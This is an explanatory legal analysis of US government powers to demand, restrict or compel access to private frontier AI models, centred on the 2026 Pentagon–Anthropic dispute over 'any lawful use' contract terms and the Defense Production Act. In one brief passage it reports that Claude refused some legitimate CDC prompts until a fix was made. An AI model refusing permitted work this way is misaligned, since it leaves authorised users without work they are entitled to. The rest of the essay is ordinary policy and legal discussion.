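# Legal gaps in government power over private frontier AI models, and the risk of control by a few officials

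## What it means for a government to demand access to a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. Private companies build and own these models in the United States. For example, Anthropic makes Claude, Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI makes the GPT series. Governments want to use the strongest models in their own work, including defense. They also want to see new models before the public does and to decide who else may have them. Few laws address these aims directly. In 2026, US officials relied mostly on older statutes about production, procurement and exports, and sometimes on requests without a statutory basis.

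### How anyone gets to use a model

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers generally keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to computers run by the developer or a partner, which send back an answer. The customer never has the weights, so the developer can refuse a request, change the model or close the account.

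A customer with an account faces two kinds of limit. The first is the usage policy, a contract that restricts what the customer may do. A customer who breaks it can lose the account, but the contract does not itself stop the model from answering. The second is the model's trained-in tendency to refuse certain requests, which is part of its weights. Lawyers can strike a contract clause in an afternoon, but removing a trained-in refusal takes engineers, computing time and a new round of testing.

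### Five different demands

"Access" can mean at least five things, and they cost the developer very different amounts.

The mildest form of access is use on ordinary terms. In April 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic judged a new Mythos model too dangerous for general release and let only the US government and a few dozen companies test it. Anthropic set the terms and could have refused the government access.

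A government may instead want the same model without the developer's limits. It then asks for an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use the model for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic had a dispute over such a clause with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025). According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic refused a term that would have covered fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The argument for the clause is that elected officials, not a vendor, should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. The argument against it is that some of these uses are barely regulated yet, so "lawful" may rule out less than it seems to.

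Removing a developer's usage policy does not remove the refusals trained into its model. A government that wants those gone too is demanding labor, because the developer's staff would have to retrain the model into a product they have chosen not to make. Whether the government can compel that work is one of the harder questions about the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

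The largest concession would be the model's weights. A government that held them could run the model on its own closed networks, which would help with secret work and protect it against a supplier that goes bankrupt or withdraws in a crisis. It could also copy and alter the model with nobody outside watching. The handover would be nearly irreversible, because even after a contract expired, no one could be certain that every copy had been deleted. Each new holder would also add another place from which the weights could be stolen.

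Finally, officials may want to control who else gets the model, which they can do without using it themselves. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer, this was the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Such a decision hurts customers as well as the developer.

Compelled access occurs when a developer gives a government access to a model because of a legal order or a credible threat of one. Even an ordinary sale can become compelled access if officials threaten the seller. Access control is a government decision about who else may use a model, and when. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats training, the release of weights and access through an API as separate points at which a government could require approval, so a rule about one need not apply to the others.

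### Where the power would come from

An American official needs legal authority to give a company an order. That authority usually comes from a statute, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA), in which Congress has delegated some of its own power to the president or an agency. A well-drafted delegation specifies who decides, what they must find first, and how the company can object.

Most emergency powers also come from statutes. The one that mattered most in 2026 was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The U.S. Supreme Court described how it works in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates mainly abroad and declare a national emergency. He may then investigate, regulate or prohibit a long list of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.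 Ending an emergency is harder than declaring one, because if the president objects, Congress needs majorities large enough to override a veto. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

That leaves the president's own constitutional authority. Article II of the Constitution gives the president "the executive Power" without defining its scope. The Constitution Annotated's *Article II—Executive Branch* (2022) traces the dispute over that scope to 1793, when George Washington declared the country neutral in a European war without asking Congress. Alexander Hamilton defended him by arguing that the powers listed in Article II are only the main examples of a general grant. James Madison replied that under this reading no citizen could guess what sort of government he lived under. Presidents have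 tended to side with Hamilton.

### The steel mills and Justice Jackson's three categories

The leading case on all three sources is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before that, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The government's lawyers argued that even a short stoppage would endanger the nation and that the president had inherent power to prevent it.

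The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. In the opinions, reprinted by FindLaw, Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947 and rejected it. The DPA, then not quite two years old, did contain a procedure for taking property, but the government had not followed it, calling it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. So officials had a lawful route of some kind but found it too slow. That complaint persists, and it has some merit in a field that moves as fast as AI.

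Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in a separate opinion, which has had more lasting practical use than Black's. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* presents it as the Court's method for deciding how closely to scrutinize a president's action. Jackson sorted such actions by what Congress had done about them.

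- Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its maximum, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress may hold the same power. He expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory, and he noted that a passive Congress in practice invites the president to act.
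- The action is incompatible with what Congress wants. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

Justice Jackson placed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had passed three statutes on such situations and Truman had used none of them.

Much of the argument in any AI case will be over which of Jackson's categories applies. Suppose an official orders a developer to hand over its weights. The government's lawyer cites a broad, old statute and says Congress authorized the order. The company's lawyer answers that the statute concerns something else or, as a stronger argument, that Congress required a different procedure and the official skipped it. The order could fall at either end of Jackson's scale, depending on how a judge reads a few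 words in a statute from 1950 or 1977.

Jackson thought that governments needed emergency powers. He considered it a strength of the American system that Congress can grant them in advance, through statutes that lie dormant until a president invokes them. The attorney general had listed ninety-nine such grants in 1939. People could read these statutes to learn the extent of the power and their own rights under it, which they could not do when a president claimed a power without a statute. Jackson also suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", and he warned that courts could not preserve Congress's power if Congress let it slip away.

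### The major questions doctrine and the 2026 tariff case

Courts can also block officials who stretch the powers a statute gives them. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance, on the theory that Congress does not normally grant such powers in vague language. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not include the power to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

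*Learning Resources*, decided on February 20, 2026, concerned the tariffs President Donald Trump had imposed on nearly every trading partner under IEEPA, an emergency statute. The act lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. Six justices held that it authorizes none, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, and only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

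The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, which are meant to leave room for the unforeseen, or to foreign affairs, where Congress often wants the president to have flexibility. In the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Roberts rejected any exception for emergencies. He also refused an exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, but he did not decide whether the doctrine applies to other foreign-affairs powers. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

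Some months before the tariff ruling, Mark and Scher concluded that the major questions doctrine would require Congress to pass new legislation before any agency could run an approval system for AI models. That still looks right for a licensing scheme that covered the whole industry, but it is much less clear for an order to a single company or an export restriction that officials can defend as foreign policy. The doctrine also had less support among the justices than the result suggests. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Ronald Levin pointed out that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without the doctrine, and that Barrett now treats it as ordinary statutory interpretation. Levin expects the doctrine to matter less than once seemed likely. A company fighting a national security order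 would do better to argue that the statute, plainly read, does not authorize the order, since that argument persuaded all six justices in the tariff majority.

The First Amendment is not clearly a defense either. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but probably not the weights, though they stress that the law on software as speech is unsettled.

### Three kinds of legal gap

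A legal gap exists where the law does not address a matter, is ambiguous about it, or grants power over it without a standard, a procedure or an end date.

No federal statute requires a developer to show a new model to the government before releasing it. The executive order of June 2, 2026 that set up such reviews calls them voluntary and, as HSF Kramer notes, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

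The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. It is unclear whether "services" includes retraining a model, and no court has had to decide the question.

The government can use some powers without rulemaking. For example, the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires it to get an export license, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule.

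These gaps call for different responses. Where the law is silent, a company may in theory refuse a demand, but the outcome depends on how much pressure officials can apply. Where a statute is ambiguous, the company can contest the demand in court, if it can wait for a ruling. An open-ended grant of power leaves the company in the worst position, because the official may have done exactly what the law permits. There is a case for leaving some of these gaps open. The government has argued in court that legislators cannot list every emergency in advance, and that a statute that tried to would fail when it was most needed.

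### The older statutes and the 2024 memo

None of this surprised specialists. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo on what the government could do about frontier models if Congress passed nothing new. Its eleven sections cover the possible legal tools in order of likely usefulness, starting with the DPA and then export controls. The other promising tools were IEEPA, conditions on federal funding and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. Less promising tools, such as the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law, came later.

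The memo examined oversight, meaning the tracking and licensing of AI hardware, training and the spread of finished models. It concluded that existing law could not support a full system of that kind, and that a president should not normally create one without Congress. Parts of one already existed, because President Joe Biden's administration had used the DPA's information-gathering section to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. The memo considered the main public objections to this use legally dubious, but it also called the use unusual for peacetime, since earlier surveys under that section had covered an industry at a single point in time and this one had no end date.

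The memo's forecasts have held up fairly well. It predicted new uses of export controls on AI in the near future, and it described the "is informed" letter two years before Anthropic received an export-control order. It presented the DPA as less of a concern, because ordering companies to put other work ahead of dangerous models would be unprecedentedly aggressive and recent administrations had been hesitant. Even in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had used the act's priority powers to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, never to hold an industry back. But a later administration may be less hesitant, and the Institute for Law & AI had found little in the text of the act that would restrain it.

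### Events of 2026

The dates in June come from HSF Kramer.

- February 20: The U.S. Supreme Court rules that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.
- February 27 and March 3: Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, order federal agencies to stop using its products and bar defense contractors from doing business with it, as the court order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) recounts.
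- March 9: Anthropic sues in California, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*.
- March 26: Judge Rita Lin grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026).
- June 2: The White House issues Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government review of new models for up to 30 days before release.
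- June 12: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 25: News outlets report that the administration has asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6.
- June 26: The government lets Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users.
- June 30: The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models.
- August 27: Judge Lin permanently blocks the designation at issue in the California case, MeriTalk reports.
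- September 25: A federal appeals court upholds a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic, made under a different law; ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) covers the ruling.
- September 29: The White House presents an accord with AI companies and a new executive order, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports.
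- October 4: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
- October 15: The task force, under four named officials, adopts its charter and starts a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports.

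## The "any lawful use" term in government AI contracts

No statute clearly lets a US defense secretary order a software company to drop its usage policy, but the secretary can refuse to buy from a company that keeps one. Because the seller consents to the contract's terms, the government needs only its general authority to make purchases. Courts have little to review, because a company that signed a term voluntarily can hardly argue later that the government lacked the power to impose it. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but she treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor.

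Requiring an "any lawful use" term is fair enough while the seller can turn down the contract, and one office declining one product is an ordinary purchasing decision. But when a buyer as large as the Pentagon puts the term in every AI contract, the effect on the industry is close to that of a regulation, without anyone having gone through the steps a regulation requires.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026

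Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the "any lawful use" term standard in part of one sentence of a six-page memorandum on military AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add it to any contract through which the department buys AI services. He also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

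Hegseth justified the term by the need for speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made that a primary criterion for future purchases. That schedule is a practical reason to use one standard term, since negotiating with each vendor over each new model could easily take longer than 30 days.

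The memorandum provides very little in the way of legal limits. It cites no statute for the term, does not define "lawful", names nobody to settle close cases, provides for no public comment and has no end date. It also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, and directed the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line. Many of the rules on what the military may do with AI are department policy, so Hegseth was making some of the department's own limits easier to lift while requiring vendors to allow any lawful use.

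### The negotiations with Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. The version in force in January 2026 allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

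Both prohibitions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a danger at the time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

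The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that offers commercial models to the department's three million personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two old prohibitions.

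From December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued the point by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and a mistake could be grave. He also worried that a model used for surveillance might unreliably follow its user's intentions and collect more about Americans than the user wanted. His legal objection was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the current rules. Better models might one day resolve the concerns about reliability, but resolving the legal objection would require a change in the law.

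Amodei wrote in a January 15 email that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in military operations. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which lends some support to the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier was making a moral choice on its behalf. Still, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

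Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term and threatened a supply chain risk designation or an order under the Defense Production Act if it did not. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

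### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline and published the main wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two match Anthropic's. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes the suspicion that OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker, because Hegseth probably would not have granted OpenAI what he had just denied Anthropic.

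The Pentagon contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow refer back to existing rules. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department dropped its own requirement and no law or regulation imposed one, this limit would no longer apply. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) said the contract in general relies on policies that the department can change.

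OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for one department policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for a testing requirement. The surveillance provisions refer to "applicable" directives, with no date.

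OpenAI's technical controls are a better argument. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps staff with security clearances involved, so it can check compliance with its red lines in a way that Anthropic could not. The company says that cloud-only supply rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on the device itself. These controls are probably more effective against weapons than against surveillance. Screening software can detect a request for a person's movements, but it would have difficulty determining whether that person is American or whether the contract allows the purpose.

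Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's surveillance claim "misleading at best". On March 2, after several days of such criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and expressly covers commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had only raised more questions about how far the company would go for the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

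Hegseth's memorandum covers any company that sells AI services to the department, so new contracts with xAI and Google must also include the "any lawful use" term. Annett and Giordano describe plans to integrate xAI's model, Grok, across classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI developer, which would give xAI and Google a precedent if they wanted extra limits.

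### An example: location data bought from a broker

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records for several million phones from a data broker, which got them from weather apps and games. Some of the phones belong to Americans. An analyst asks a model to find every phone that regularly appears at a certain foreign consulate in a US city, then use each phone's location at night to work out where its owner lives. A model could do this for the whole file, while a team of people could do it for only a handful of phones.

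Few laws limit the government's power to buy people's location data from brokers. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over long-term location records. The Court did not address data that a broker sells willingly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 mainly regulates wiretaps and other specified ways of collecting information, and buying data on the open market does not easily fit any of them. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights. It would be more relevant if an agency used the data to look for people at a protest, but even then it has exceptions.

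Most of the rules that apply come from the executive branch. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, lets agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. The Pentagon's 2016 manual of such procedures counts information that the public can buy as publicly available. The order and the manual impose limits, including on an agency's purpose and on how long it may keep the data, but the department's own lawyers and supervisors apply them. No judge reviews an agency's plan in advance unless the agency applies for a warrant, and the people whose data it holds are unlikely to find out and sue.

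A bare "any lawful use" term would probably permit the search if officials found a proper intelligence purpose for it. Anthropic's policy would probably have forbidden it as mass surveillance of Americans, though Anthropic and the government could have disagreed about how many Americans make it "mass". Anthropic also might never have found out about the search. OpenAI's original contract banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, and a search with a defined intelligence purpose is arguably constrained.

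The March 2 language is much stronger. It forbids an analyst from using purchased data to find out where Americans live, because that is deliberate tracking. It is less clear whether it forbids a search aimed at the consulate's foreign staff that also turns up American visitors, because the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. The contract does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, which seem most likely to want such a search and would negotiate their own contracts.

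### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is about accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which funds them and can forbid what it opposes, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each vendor keeps its own list of forbidden uses, then what a soldier may do depends on which company won the contract, and a company might change its list during a war. In his February 26 statement, Amodei accepted much of this argument. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

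The usual reply is that the term relies on rules that Congress did not write. In the consulate example, the rules that matter most are an executive order and a department manual. For autonomous weapons, the main rule is a department directive. The president can change the order alone, and officials under him can change the manual and the directive. A vendor that signs a bare "any lawful use" term agrees in advance to whatever those officials decide to allow during the contract.

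That reply is only partly convincing. Congress may have left these matters to the executive on purpose, and a vendor's veto is a poor substitute for a statute. A company answers to its owners and can drop its limits when business requires, as Anthropic did with most of its own during these talks. But the accountability argument is strongest where Congress has made a choice or where voters can see what officials are doing, and a classified search of purchased data meets neither condition. Brown wrote that people should not have to "rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". That seems right, and a contract between a lab and an agency cannot remove the need for that trust.

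The dispute may have mattered less in practice than it appeared to. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use its models for it. If so, Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have blocked little that the department planned to do. Three days after the deadline passed, the Pentagon agreed to an explicit surveillance limit with OpenAI. It seems to have objected at least partly to a vendor insisting on the limit.

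### The civilian version

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, proposed a similar term but backed down. Its draft clause of March 6, 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

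The next sentence of the draft added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The draft therefore seemed to forbid trained-in refusals without requiring anyone to remove them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered such refusals in 2025 when it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix.

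Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors objected to the lawful-purpose license, to a ban on foreign AI components and to GSA's informal way of making the rule. GSA's revised draft of June 17 dropped both the license and the ban on refusals. Under the draft, the government could use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA also added a provision that contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

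In late September, GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its own purchasing regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause at once and that it would take effect on October 19. It lasts until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which has no date yet. Will does not describe the lawful-purpose license as restored in the changes since June, so the narrower license has probably survived. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, and GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts on November 6.

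The final clause still leaves officials some discretion. The government may suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems. It may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause's critics find alarmingly vague. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though with less leeway than the earlier drafts gave.

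GSA dropped the lawful-purpose license after public comment, while Hegseth imposed his term by memorandum without inviting comment. GSA also had less reason to insist, because civilian agencies do not fight wars. Trump's February 27 order to stop using Anthropic's products had covered civilian agencies too. But on October 27, a month after the appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of the company, GSA expanded its own agreement with Anthropic. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the expanded agreement will give federal agencies 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase.

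## The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare past the February 27 deadline, and the government issued no order under the DPA. Hegseth and President Trump used other measures against the company, so no court has decided whether the DPA would have let the Pentagon impose its terms.

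Whether the Defense Production Act would have authorized an order against Anthropic depends on what the order demanded. The day after the threat, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the act clearly covers priority access to the same Claude that other customers buy. He considered it a close question whether the act covers Claude without its usage policy, and thought the government would have a harder time still justifying an order to retrain the model.

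### What remains of the 1950 act

Congress passed the DPA in the first months of the Korean War. The original act had seven titles, and Congress let four expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four had allowed presidents to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans.

Of the act's powers, the power to requisition property would most naturally have covered taking a model's weights. Truman's lawyers found its procedure too slow for seizing the steel mills in 1952, and the power ended in 1953. If a president now used another part of the act to order Anthropic to hand over its weights, the company could argue that Congress once granted a power to take property and then chose to let it end.

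Titles I, III and VII remain. Title III lets the president expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies, and presidents of both parties have used it freely. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists clean energy under Biden and natural gas under Trump among its recent uses. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". A company can turn down a Title III subsidy, but Title I gives the president the power to compel.

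### How Title I works

One long sentence in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* gives the president the main powers of Title I.

The president can require a company to perform a defense contract before its other work. Agencies do this every day by attaching a rating to an order. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* describes two ratings, DO and DX. A DX order takes priority over a DO order, and both take priority over unrated commercial work. The Commerce Department administers the system.

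The president can also make a company accept a defense contract if he finds the company "capable" of performing it. The law grants this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", so a company has some room to argue that the government can use it to set the order in which work gets done, but not to dictate what the work is.

Finally, the president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein relies on, says officials have barely used it since. Baker describes its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation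 when no one is watching".

All of these powers depend on the president's own judgment of what national defense needs, and the act defines national defense broadly. The definition, which the Mercatus Center quotes, includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", so it easily covers a Pentagon purchase of AI. The sentence that grants the powers does not require the president to publish an order or give it an end date, and it does not limit how the government uses what it obtains.

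The president may also have to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service presents this finding as a requirement for using Title I in general. If so, it would have been awkward for Hegseth, who had told Amodei that other vendors would sell to the Pentagon without such limits. But the condition concerns a "material", and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* has a separate section on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The government would probably answer that the condition applies only to such controls, not to an order to one company for a software service.

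Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including a power to demand reports and records from companies. That power does not let officials require a company to make or sell anything.

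### Priority access to Claude

If Anthropic had too little computing power to answer every request at once, a rated order would require it to answer the Pentagon's requests before those of its commercial customers. The Pentagon would still get the same model on the same terms.

The government's case for such an order is very strong, because agencies ordinarily use Title I this way and already use it to buy software and IT services. Anthropic's best reply would have been the practical point that it was not making the Pentagon wait, so there was no delay for a rating to fix. It could also have objected to an order so large that it crowded out most other customers, but the act leaves the scale to the president.

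A priority rating would also have been of little use to Hegseth. It puts a contract ahead of other orders but doesn't change its terms, and his existing contract included the two bans.

### Claude without its usage policy

Rozenshtein thought this was the most likely demand, and the negotiations support his view, since the two sides had spent months arguing over contract language. Both sides' legal arguments start from a disagreement about what Anthropic sells.

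The argument for the government is that Claude is the same model, with the same weights and abilities, whatever the contract says. Anthropic enforced the two bans only through the contract, so lifting them would not have required any engineering changes. On this view, an order would only set new terms for an existing product. The allocation power seems to allow that, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

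Anthropic provides Claude as a service, and the limits on its use are part of that service. It did not offer anyone Claude without the two bans. An order for unrestricted Claude would therefore require a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize the government to demand.

The Commerce Department's regulation at 15 C.F.R. § 700.13 gives Anthropic some support because it lists cases in which a supplier may reject a rated order. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), these include a buyer who will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment" and an order for "an item not supplied" or "a service not performed". Anthropic could have cited both, since the Pentagon was refusing Anthropic's regular terms and asking for a service the company did not perform.

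But the opening words of the regulation, as reprinted by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, could work against Anthropic. They let a supplier reject an order only if the supplier "does not discriminate among customers". Anthropic had given its national security customers a looser usage policy than its commercial ones, so the government could argue that its terms were negotiable rather than regularly established. Anthropic could reply that its policy for national security work had always contained the two bans, even if it relaxed other restrictions.

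The more serious weakness is that the grounds for rejection apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The commerce secretary, who serves the same president as the defense secretary, can therefore direct a company to accept an order. Doing so would at least have required a second department to back the demand, but not a judge's approval, a public hearing or any particular finding.

The government might also have avoided § 700.13, which covers rated orders, by issuing an allocation order instead. Allocation orders fall under a separate part of the regulations, which includes a section titled "Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order".

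Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the act applies to AI systems, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but suspects that the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. That may be right if a court reads only the words about conditions, but it is less clear if the court starts with the verb "allocate". To allocate something usually means to divide a limited supply among the people who want it, as the government did with copper. The Pentagon already had Claude and was not short of it. It objected to the limits on how it could use the model, and a judge might doubt that a power to share out supplies includes a power to strike terms from a contract the government itself had signed. The tariff case gives some reason to take this argument seriously, since six justices there refused to read a large power into an ordinary verb.

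### A retrained Claude

The purpose of an order to retrain Claude would be to remove its refusals, so that it would help with tasks such as selecting targets.

The government would have three arguments for this. First, the act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and a frontier model is plausibly such an item. Second, agencies including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have long held that the act can make a company accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily supply. Third, Anthropic already made Claude Gov for national security customers, so the government could argue that tailoring Claude to official needs was a service the company sold as part of its regular business.

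But a model with different weights and behavior looks much more like a new product than the old model under a new contract does. Baker rejects the agencies' broad reading. If Congress had wanted companies to accept orders for products they do not ordinarily supply, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine would also push a court toward a narrower reading, as would § 700.13 unless the Commerce Department intervened. The regulation also lets a supplier reject orders for items that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years. This might protect a developer that kept a version without refusals for internal testing.

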